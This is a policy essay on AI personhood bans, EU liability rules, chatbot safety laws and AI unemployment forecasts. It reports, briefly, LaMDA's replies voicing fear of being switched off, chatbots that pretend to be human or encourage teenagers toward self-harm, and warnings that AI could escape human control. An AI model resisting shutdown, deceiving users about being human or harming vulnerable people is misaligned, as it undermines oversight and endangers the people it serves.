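The Commission left electronic persons out of its AI strategy of April 2018, and in 2019 two of its expert groups opposed the idea. The group on liability concluded that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality, because the law could and should attribute the harm they cause to existing persons or bodies. The Parliament reversed its position in October 2020, when it adopted a new resolution on liability by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution started from the premise that AI systems have neither legal personality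 nor a human conscience.

The European Parliament's resolutions of October 2020 cite the 2017 resolution, and the Commission cited those later resolutions when it proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, which the EU adopted in 2024. Whether the 2017 resolution helped lead to the Act depends on how much influence "helped" implies. The 2017 text called for common definitions, a European agency for robotics and AI, and ethical rules for designers, including that robots should be identifiable as robots. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

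But the Commission had better reasons to act. National leaders had asked for a European approach to AI in October 2017, and Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation when she became the Commission's president in 2019. The AI Act places duties on the companies that build and use AI, graded by risk, and does not deal with compensation, the problem Delvaux had started from. The resolution probably made AI a respectable subject for European legislators somewhat sooner, but there would very likely have been an AI Act without it. I know of no reason to think the resolution's reference to the Golem helped bring the Act about.

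The compensation problem took longer to address. The Commission had begun reviewing the 1985 directive before the Parliament voted, and a replacement passed in 2024. The new directive counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove one. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but dropped the proposal in 2025.

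### Trees, an orangutan and a robot brothel

The first American law on AI personhood had little to do with AI. In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House, introduced a bill to deny personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". As Liebman notes, humans are animals and companies are arguably inanimate objects, so within days she offered a substitute that specified "nonhuman animals" and explicitly protected companies. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022.

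Nichols told a committee that the problem hadn't arisen in Idaho and that the bill was "proactive". Her examples came from elsewhere, and Liebman checked them. She said a tree had been given personhood and owned a house. The tree is an oak in Athens, Georgia, which according to local legend owns itself and the ground within eight feet, but no court has ever ruled on it. She said an orangutan had kept its personhood when it moved from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeal court had already struck out the part of the ruling that recognized it as a person. Her example about machines was a brothel in Texas that was "getting ready to give workers' rights" to its robots. A Canadian company had planned to open a business with sex dolls in Houston in 2018, but the city banned it, and nobody seems to have mentioned rights for the dolls.

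Nichols mentioned the robot mostly as a joke, calling it "one of my favorites". She said the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal rights for animals. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, complained in 2024 of environmentalists who used personhood "as a weapon", and most of the witnesses against the bill wanted to protect the Great Salt Lake. Both laws would probably have passed even if AI had not been on their lists of things denied personhood.

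The best-known claim that a machine was sentient came about ten weeks after Idaho's governor signed the law. On 11 June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found that the evidence didn't support it. The company dismissed Lemoine in July.

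The LaMDA affair got worldwide coverage, but there is little evidence that it led to the laws on AI personhood. Idaho's law came too early to be a response, and the reasons that sponsors elsewhere reportedly gave don't include the affair. In North Dakota, Cole Christensen said that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). LaMDA may still have made machine minds a more familiar topic.

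| State | Became law | What it does about AI | Sponsors' main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | March 2022 | Bars personhood | Protecting farming and the use of natural resources |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for reading state law | Fear that digital systems would replace government |
| Utah | March 2024 | Bars public bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising personhood | Stopping environmentalists from using personhood in court |
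| Tennessee | April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" | Robot chief executives, chatbots on ballots, deaths linked to chatbots |

Only two of the four laws usually counted as bans on AI personhood clearly are bans. North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it, as Liebman points out. The resulting law works through a definition, as does Tennessee's. All four laws concern legal status, although critics often describe the whole movement as an attempt to legislate on consciousness. The bills declaring that AI has no mind had not passed by September 2026.

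### From nature to AI

Since 2025 the bills have mostly been about AI alone. By September 2026 legislators in 12 states had introduced one, and the same four had become law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). That month Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, announced another (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

Bills that deny personhood to AI apparently win support from both parties when they don't also deny it to rivers. In Idaho and Utah, where the bills covered both, Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against. Tennessee's House passed a bill that left rivers out by 93 to 2 and its Senate by 26 to 6, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar one by 94 to 2.

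Many of the bills share wording across states. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all had bills that barred the same 11 categories from legal personhood as Utah's law, including weather and astronomical objects, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. A newer group of bills declares AI non-sentient. The definition of AI in Missouri's *Senate Bill No. 859* begins with the same words as the definition in Ohio's bill. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer study of the bills, reports ample evidence of coordination, almost no organised opposition and little input from experts.

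Copying bills is normal in American state legislatures and doesn't make a law bad. It also fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. A legislator who is worried about chatbots and has a few weeks to file a bill will find one on personhood ready to use.

In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cited teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. That harm is real, but no one thinks the teenagers died because Tennessee law treated a chatbot as a person. Excluding chatbots from the legal definition of a person does nothing to change how they talk to other teenagers. The sponsors made an error of cause, in the sense used earlier, because the image of a machine claiming human status led them to a remedy for a different problem.

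Most of the other bills stalled. Oklahoma's died in the state Senate. In Missouri, an earlier version of a broader AI bill had contained an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". The state Senate passed the broader bill on 6 May 2026, but a House committee voted against it six days later, according to FastDemocracy.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the clearest example of the newer kind. As introduced in 2025, it would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" throughout state law, and none could be "considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". AI systems also could not marry, own property or serve as company directors.

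Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wanted to define what "will forever and always be non-sentient", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He based the distinction on the *imago Dei*, the doctrine that humans are made in the image of God. Lemoine had also said that his opinion about LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs. Both men are entitled to their beliefs, but those beliefs are not evidence about whether software is sentient.

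The bill defines AI so broadly that it includes systems based on simple rules. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University pointed out that spellcheckers and satellite navigation would qualify. The bill's declaration that AI has no feelings is uncontroversial for a spellchecker, but it is a problem because it also covers every future system.

The more useful clauses make the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and developers liable for defects. A company can't reduce its liability by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained", and any attempt to hold the AI itself liable is void. All of these clauses would work just as well without the declaration about sentience.

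The liability clauses have problems of their own. If a chatbot encourages a boy to hurt himself, the boy is the "user". His parents could still sue the company that runs the chatbot, because the definition of "owner" is wide enough to include it, but the company's lawyers would surely point to the clause that spares developers from liability for misuse. Claggett has said that he doesn't want to blame companies whose software is "correct".

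### Whether the laws keep companies liable

The best argument for a personhood ban, which also defeated the proposal for electronic persons in Brussels, is that if an AI system could be sued in its own right, its maker might direct the injured party to an entity with no money. Cody Maynard, the sponsor in Oklahoma, said he wanted to ensure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported Ohio's bill for that reason. TechNet, whose members include leading AI firms, opposed the bill and called its liability rules an existential risk for developers, which at least suggests that the rules had some force.

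AI personhood also poses risks that grow with the technology. One company could copy a digital person a million times, and if each copy could vote or own shares, the company would control a million voters or shareholders. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for the most capable systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They don't rule out artificial consciousness, which shows that one can firmly oppose AI personhood without any law about what machines feel.

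The simplest objection to the bans is that they forbid something that wasn't happening. No American court has recognised an AI system as a person. AI Frontiers concludes that the main effect is to stop judges from doing so in future, which is a small benefit. If the worry is that companies will blame the machine, legislatures have a more direct remedy that doesn't require a theory of personhood. California, as Kalantry notes, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

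A less obvious objection is that personhood might one day make AI easier to control. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that an advanced AI agent with property and contracts would have something to lose, so courts could punish it for breaking the law. The agent would need goals, but it wouldn't need to be conscious. No one knows whether this would work, and it could just as easily help a dangerous system gather money and influence. The argument supports studying narrow forms of personhood, and perhaps not forbidding all of them, but it hardly supports granting any now.

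Rost objects that none of the laws has a sunset clause or any provision for scientific review. He suggests a ban that expires after ten years unless renewed, or one that legislators must revisit if a body such as the National Academies reports a real change in the science. That seems sensible and easy to adopt. But he overstates his case when he writes that every such law closes the question "permanently", because a state legislature can repeal its own statute whenever it likes. The worry is that legislators won't get round to it, or won't want to be seen voting in favor of AI.

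A plain ban on AI personhood is mostly harmless but not very useful policy. It guards against a real loophole that nobody had yet opened, has almost no drawbacks and can be reversed. A declaration that AI cannot be conscious is worse, because it makes no one more liable and commits the state to a claim it cannot check.

### What people believe about machine experience

The public is less certain than either Lemoine or Claggett. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 838 Americans how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. These are the median answers:

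| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Rost says researchers put the chance of sentient AI within the next decade at 25 to 30 percent, but the researchers' figure was 25 percent and the public's was 30. Researchers are more sceptical than the public about sentience in present AI, but less sceptical about it in the distant future. A law stating that AI will never be sentient adopts a view to which the typical researcher gave a 10 percent chance.

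In other surveys, the answers depended heavily on the question. The Sentience Institute, a research group, found in 2023 that one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, and that 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. When the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale, about two-thirds gave it at least some. A scale lets people admit a slight possibility, which is much easier than answering yes.

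None of these numbers is evidence about the machines. AI researchers know how the systems work, but not necessarily what gives rise to experience, and there is no agreed test for experience. Some philosophers think the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, in which case conscious AI may be possible fairly soon. Others think consciousness needs a living body. According to Rost, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

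A model trained on a vast amount of human writing will produce fluent sentences about fear of death whether or not it fears anything, so LaMDA's words were poor evidence for Lemoine's conclusion. For the same reason, a chatbot's denial that it has feelings is poor evidence against them, particularly since companies can train it to give that answer. In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported structures inside a model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. As of December 2026, claiming either that AI is sentient or that it never can be goes well beyond what anyone knows.

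### Laws about what chatbots do

While these bills circulated, other legislators were writing chatbot rules that don't depend on whether machines are sentient. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed one such law on 28 October 2026. According to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), it prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots for users under 18. Companies may not offer children a chatbot that pretends to be human, builds emotional dependency, encourages self-harm or engages in sexually explicit conversation. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports a civil penalty of up to $25,000 and a public website for complaints.

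The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet that it works. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies will have to check users' ages and offer at least one method that does not require government identification. Teenagers may get round the checks, and "emotional dependency" will be hard to define in court. But these are ordinary difficulties that regulators can learn from. A chatbot that tells a child it is human is saying something false, whether or not machines have experiences, and a company can stop it from doing so without settling that question.

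In September, California's governor instead signed legislation that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that passed chatbot laws earlier in the year. Idaho had denied personhood to AI four years before and evidently still saw a need for chatbot rules.

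A New Jersey bill takes a similarly practical approach to liability. Lawyers in some states still argue over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and the rules for suing over each are very different. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that clearing this up would help everybody. According to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), the bill would class chatbots as products, so a provider could be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. Consumer groups drafted the model for the bill under the slogan that chatbots are products, not people. The personhood bans carry nearly the same message, but this bill's legal effect comes from classing chatbots as products rather than from denying that they are people. The bill was still in committee in mid-November 2026.

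It's hard to show that the personhood bills have held back laws of this kind, and the same people often propose both. Maynard's package in Oklahoma included a bill to protect minors from harmful chatbots, which, like his personhood bill, passed the House and died in the Senate. The personhood bills do take up some of legislators' attention, though. Maynard told Oklahoma Watch, in an article republished by HPPR, that he can run only eight bills a year and has to choose them very carefully, and in 2026 he used one of them to try to establish that AI is not a person.

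## Mass unemployment forecasts and the policies they prompted

Forecasts that AI will put a large share of people out of work have come in two waves since 2013. The first is best known for an Oxford estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In the second, which began in 2025, the heads of AI companies gave the warnings themselves, and some gave dates. Legislators had a reason to listen, since messages about jobs also did best in the October 2025 message tests. The first wave led to a lot of debate but very few laws. With American unemployment at 4 percent, the second has produced many bills and a few modest laws.

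### How the 47 percent was calculated

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which existing jobs computers could take over. They used descriptions of 702 occupations from a US Department of Labor database. With a group of machine learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, giving each a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

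An algorithm then extended these judgements to the other 632 occupations. It used nine scores from the database, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. The scores measure how much a job demands of three things computers did badly in 2013: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. The algorithm learned from the 70 labelled jobs how the scores related to the labels, and gave each occupation a number f, which is higher the more the job resembles those labelled 1. A standard formula turns f into a probability:

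probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives about 0.88. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. By their count, the high-risk occupations had 47 percent of US employment in 2010, the medium-risk ones 19 percent and the low-risk ones 33 percent.

The headline figure depends a good deal on the cut-off. The data covered about 138 million jobs, so an occupation with 3 million workers adds about two percentage points if its probability is 0.71, and nothing if it is 0.69.

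Frey and Osborne tested the algorithm by training it on half of the labelled jobs and having it predict the labels of the other half. It scored nearly 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. This shows that their labels were consistent, but not that they were correct. Nobody could check the predictions against real outcomes, because machines had not yet taken over the jobs.

The 47 percent was not a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, as well as any new jobs that automation might create. Their timescale was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". But some of their sentences read like a forecast, such as the one saying that most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff "are likely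 to be substituted by computer capital".

Journalists mostly reported the number without mentioning these limits. In 2015 the BBC published an online calculator that applied the same method to Britain and gave readers a percentage risk for the job they typed in. Someone who saw 95 percent next to their job could easily conclude that they would soon be out of work.

### From 47 percent to 9

Critics mainly objected that Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day, while another spends half the week talking clients through their tax problems. Software could replace the first long before the second, but an estimate for the whole occupation assigns both the same risk.

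*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used survey data on individual workers' tasks to estimate that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria, and was about 9 percent in the United States. The paper attributed the gap between its results and higher, occupation-based estimates to the fact that many people in "high-risk" occupations spend much of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. A later OECD study that also accounted for differences between workers estimated the average at about 14 percent.

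The lower number soon led to a reassuring headline too. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) answered its question with "Well, probably not". This also went further than the evidence, because 9 percent, like the higher number, was an estimate of what machines could do, not what employers would do. Nor was it an independent check on the technology, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and recalculated them for individual workers. Any errors in the original judgements about computers would therefore also affect the new estimate.

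Some of those judgements were wrong. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mostly low-wage, low-skill work, and thought creative and social intelligence would protect managers, engineers and scientists for decades. That was reasonable in 2013, but generative AI is good at writing text and software, and software development is now among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen most clearly. Critics mainly disputed the 47 percent figure, but the mistake about which jobs were exposed may have mattered more for policy. For example, a government that responded by teaching lorry drivers to program would have sent them towards the wrong occupation.

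### The robot tax

In December 2016 the White House published a report on automation that put the share of threatened jobs between 9 and 47 percent. That range was too wide to plan around, and the report gave similarly general advice, recommending investment in AI, training, and stronger support such as unemployment insurance. Three months later Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury secretary, made a forecast that has held up worse than either estimate when he said that job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen".

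One bold proposal of the period was to tax robots. In a draft for the European Parliament, Mady Delvaux suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for tax and social security. She also wanted governments to consider a basic income. The Parliament dropped both ideas from the resolution it adopted on 16 February 2017, but kept a request that the European Commission monitor which jobs were appearing and disappearing.

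The next day the news site Quartz published an interview in which Bill Gates supported a robot tax. Gates said that if a factory worker earns $50,000, the government taxes that income, so it should impose a similar level of tax on a robot that does the same work. Later that year South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation, a change newspapers called the world's first robot tax.

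Supporters of a robot tax had a reasonable point about fairness. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo later found that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software, so a company may replace a worker with a machine that is no better, just to save tax. A robot tax might also slow automation and give people time to adjust.

It is hard to decide what a robot tax should cover. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, asked why it would single out robots and not the kiosks that print boarding passes or the software that replaced typists. To tax a machine for replacing a worker, officials have to know which machine replaced whom, and that is rarely clear. If an accounting firm buys better software and then doesn't hire for two years, no particular program has replaced a particular worker. The proposal therefore depended on the assumption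 that robots replace workers one for one, which is an error about the nature of the risk as well as its size. South Korea's approach avoids this problem because a government can cut a tax break without identifying anyone who lost a job.

Given the evidence available in 2017, the Parliament was probably right to reject the tax and keep the request for data. It's hard to say how much the 47 percent estimate influenced the debate, since people were worrying about automation and jobs long before 2013.

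### The warnings of 2025

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The next month Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told staff that AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce over the following few years.

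Amodei's statement was a disputed forecast in the sense used earlier. It had a range, a date and the word "could", so people can check it, and it runs until May 2030. But Amodei sells the technology, and a warning that a product can replace half of all junior office workers also advertises what the product can do. That is a reason to want evidence from other sources, even if the warning is sincere.

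The forecast lost some of its context as others repeated it. Senator Josh Hawley, speaking in support of a bill on layoff data, said that "experts project" AI could drive unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next five years (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026). Those are Amodei's numbers, but most of the experts who spoke at a Senate hearing in July 2026 played down mass unemployment (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

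### What has happened to jobs

The United States showed no sign of mass unemployment by December 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, while others found it alarming. Investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

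Studies of the whole labour market have found that any effect of AI has been small so far. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (October 2025) described research showing that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widely used. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Federal Reserve study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that occupations more exposed to AI had lost some employment, but only among younger workers, and concluded that AI's effect on overall unemployment had been slight.

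The best evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from young workers. In *Highlights from the new revision of “Canaries in the Coal Mine?”*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to follow employment after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no economy-wide job loss from AI. But by June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed group had 89 and the other had 110. The exposed group was therefore 19 percent below the other, which is the figure reported in Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*. The gap had widened since the previous version of the study.

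Older workers in the same jobs have done much better. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that employment stayed fairly stable or grew for older software developers and customer service representatives. It adds that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. This pattern would make sense if companies were using AI for the tasks they used to give beginners.

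The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations, and concludes that AI probably isn't what is weakening the labour market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for all of young people's difficulties, but a weaker one against Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They compared young people with other young people, so a slump that hit everyone under 26 equally would not produce the gap they found.

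A slump in particular industries could explain the slowdown in employment among young workers. Technology companies, which employ many young programmers, hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told the Senate hearing that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, and that the data looked more like slower hiring than layoffs.

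### What employers say about layoffs

The most quoted number of the second wave comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts announced job cuts. American employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Giella. The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all announced cuts.

American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts blamed on AI make up less than 1 percent of the total.

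Challenger's count also relies on the reasons employers give and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes. Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part. A chief executive who attributes layoffs to AI sounds modern and avoids admitting that sales are down or that the company hired too many people in 2021, which would sound careless. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, even if AI isn't doing their work.

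The reasons a company gives for job cuts can change within days, as Amazon's did in October 2025. When it announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, its memo to staff described AI as transformative. A few days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were about the company's culture, and not really about money or even about AI, at least "not right now".

Employers can also have reasons to keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. Since 2025 New York has asked companies that give official notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI is involved. In the year after the change, no notice cited AI, according to Giella. Perhaps AI caused no mass layoffs in New York, but it seems at least as likely that companies tell investors one thing and write another on a government form. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts as AI involvement,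 without which he expects the form's checkbox to be of little use.

Even if companies answered honestly, the Challenger count would miss the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because a company that stops hiring graduates has no layoff to announce. The count could therefore overstate layoffs caused by AI while understating AI's effect on jobs.

People who want to reassure the public can misuse the same data. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts announced job cuts at 692,510 for the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 percent from the same period in 2025. Much of that drop came from government, where cuts fell 92 percent after being unusually high in 2025. Outside government, the drop was closer to a quarter.

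### Wrong or early

The warnings may have been wrong. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, cites experts who say the job market has turned out far better than forecast, even in industries thought sensitive to AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that despite the story of AI replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Economists have heard such warnings before, and so far new technology has created enough work to replace what it destroyed.

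Alternatively, the warnings may have been early. The deadline in Amodei's forecast is more than three years away, AI is improving quickly, and the gap for young workers is growing in the kind of job he named. Companies usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI in November and tying it to long-term plans.

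The data can't yet show which reading is right, because both predict roughly what has happened so far, which is low unemployment and trouble for beginners in a few occupations. The warnings will look wrong if the gap for young workers stops growing while the technology keeps improving, and early if the gap spreads to workers in their thirties. In the meantime, anyone who tells the public that AI has already caused mass unemployment, or that the danger has passed, is misleading them.

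### What legislators passed and what they proposed

Legislators have so far mainly passed laws to gather information. New York's Department of Labor added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. It took effect in October. California passed a similar law, SB 951, in September, which takes effect in July 2027. It goes further by requiring the state to publish a quarterly summary of technological job losses and study AI's effect on hiring. California's governor had also issued an executive order on AI and workforce disruption, according to *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US* (Djuric, 2026).

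Congress has mostly produced proposals. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from a research group on AI policy, reviews six bills from the year to March 2026. The bills would mainly improve data collection and support retraining through pilots, grants and tax credits. Several have sponsors from both parties. One, by Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Another, by the Republican Jim Banks and backed by the Democrat John Hickenlooper, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and set up a research hub. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act*, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, has similar sections on labour data and layoff notices.

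GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and New York's empty notices support that doubt. It also doubts that small training schemes could grow fast enough if job losses came quickly. Palagashvili's suggestions look better because they don't depend on employers' explanations for layoffs. She would link companies' survey answers about AI use to their hiring and wages, and add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then see, for example, whether companies that adopt AI hire fewer junior accountants than companies that don't.

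The most ambitious proposal is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced on 23 October 2026. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. A jobseeker's allowance would help people unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as gig workers. People who lose their jobs to technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Wyden has separately proposed a tax on data centres to raise money for workers. Republicans control the Senate and all the act's sponsors are Democrats, so it is unlikely to pass soon.

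Much of Wyden's bill predates the alarm over AI. He and Senator Michael Bennet, now a co-sponsor, published a draft in 2021, after the pandemic had shown how badly state unemployment systems worked. It included longer unemployment benefits during downturns and an allowance for jobseekers. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which proposals are developed before the opportunity to pass them arises. Even if the fear of AI turns out to be exaggerated, the proposal it has revived addresses an existing problem.

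### Four measures under two futures

A government that can't tell which reading is right can still ask which measures would be useful under both. In the table, "mild" means unemployment stays around 4 or 5 percent and beginners struggle in some office jobs. "Severe" means unemployment rises to 12 percent within three years.

| Measure | If job loss is mild | If job loss is severe | Worth having either way? |
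|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Cheap, and shows who is struggling | Gives earlier warning, but supports nobody | Yes |
| Wider unemployment insurance | Wider coverage costs something, longer benefits cost nothing | Supports millions of people and keeps them spending | Yes |
| Robot tax | Discourages useful investment | Could replace some of the lost tax on wages | No |
| Ban on some automation | Raises costs to protect a few jobs | May buy time in some occupations | Only if there is another reason for it |

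Collecting better data is the easiest policy to justify, since it costs little and improves later decisions. Unemployment insurance also helps people who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. US unemployment has passed 8.5 percent twice since the mid-1980s, after the financial crisis and during the pandemic, and longer benefits would have been useful both times.

A robot tax makes sense only if job loss is severe, and perhaps not even then, because robots are hard to define. Wyden's data centre tax is easier to collect, since data centres are buildings with identifiable owners and electricity bills. Ending tax breaks that favour machines over workers may be worthwhile on efficiency grounds, whatever job losses are forecast.

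Whether a ban on automation is sound policy depends on its purpose. A law that kept human cashiers just to save their jobs would raise prices and might only delay the losses. But some limits on automation protect people other than the workers it would replace. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes two bills that California's legislature passed in 2026. One would stop employers from firing anyone solely on the decision of an automated system, and the other would stop healthcare providers from using AI to independently perform clinical work that requires a licence. Unemployment forecasts have almost no bearing on whether these are good rules, which depends on how well the systems work and who is responsible for their mistakes.

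### Paying for unemployment that happens

Longer benefits start only when unemployment is high, so they cost nothing if job losses are mild. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 4 million of them normally unemployed, and proper support costs $10,000 for each extra unemployed person. A famous executive predicts 10 percent unemployment, or 6 million extra people out of work. The government could set up a fixed $60 billion programme for them, or pass a rule that pays $10,000 for each extra person once the rate reaches 8.5 percent.

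If the forecast is right, the fixed programme and the rule both cost $60 billion. If unemployment stays at 4 percent, the fixed programme wastes $60 billion and the rule costs nothing. If unemployment reaches 14 percent, the rule pays out $100 billion and the fixed programme is $40 billion short. The rule spends the right amount even if the executive's prediction is too high or too low, because spending depends on how many people are out of work, not on any prediction. Legislators who disagree completely about AI could also vote for the same rule, since the sceptics expect it to cost nothing.

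The rule does fail between the two extremes. At 7 percent unemployment, 3 million extra people need $30 billion and get nothing, because the trigger is 8.5 percent. A lower trigger, or several steps, would fix most of that. Some help also has to be prepared in advance, because a government can extend benefits within weeks if its computers work, but it can't train teachers or build colleges that fast. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

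The unemployment rate may also miss the people AI affects first. It counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, and in November 2026 it fell because people had stopped looking or left the workforce. A graduate who gives up on programming and goes back to college isn't counted as unemployed, and ordinary unemployment insurance rarely covers someone who has never had a job. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, losses among people like that could grow for years without bringing the rate near 8.5 percent. A second trigger, based on the share of people in their twenties who have a job, would catch more of them.

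## Extinction warnings and the campaigns over frontier AI laws

Dario Amodei, who forecast the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, has also warned that AI could escape human control. Many researchers share that fear, including some who have no AI product to sell. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reduces the argument to two claims: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and this AI may not share their goals.

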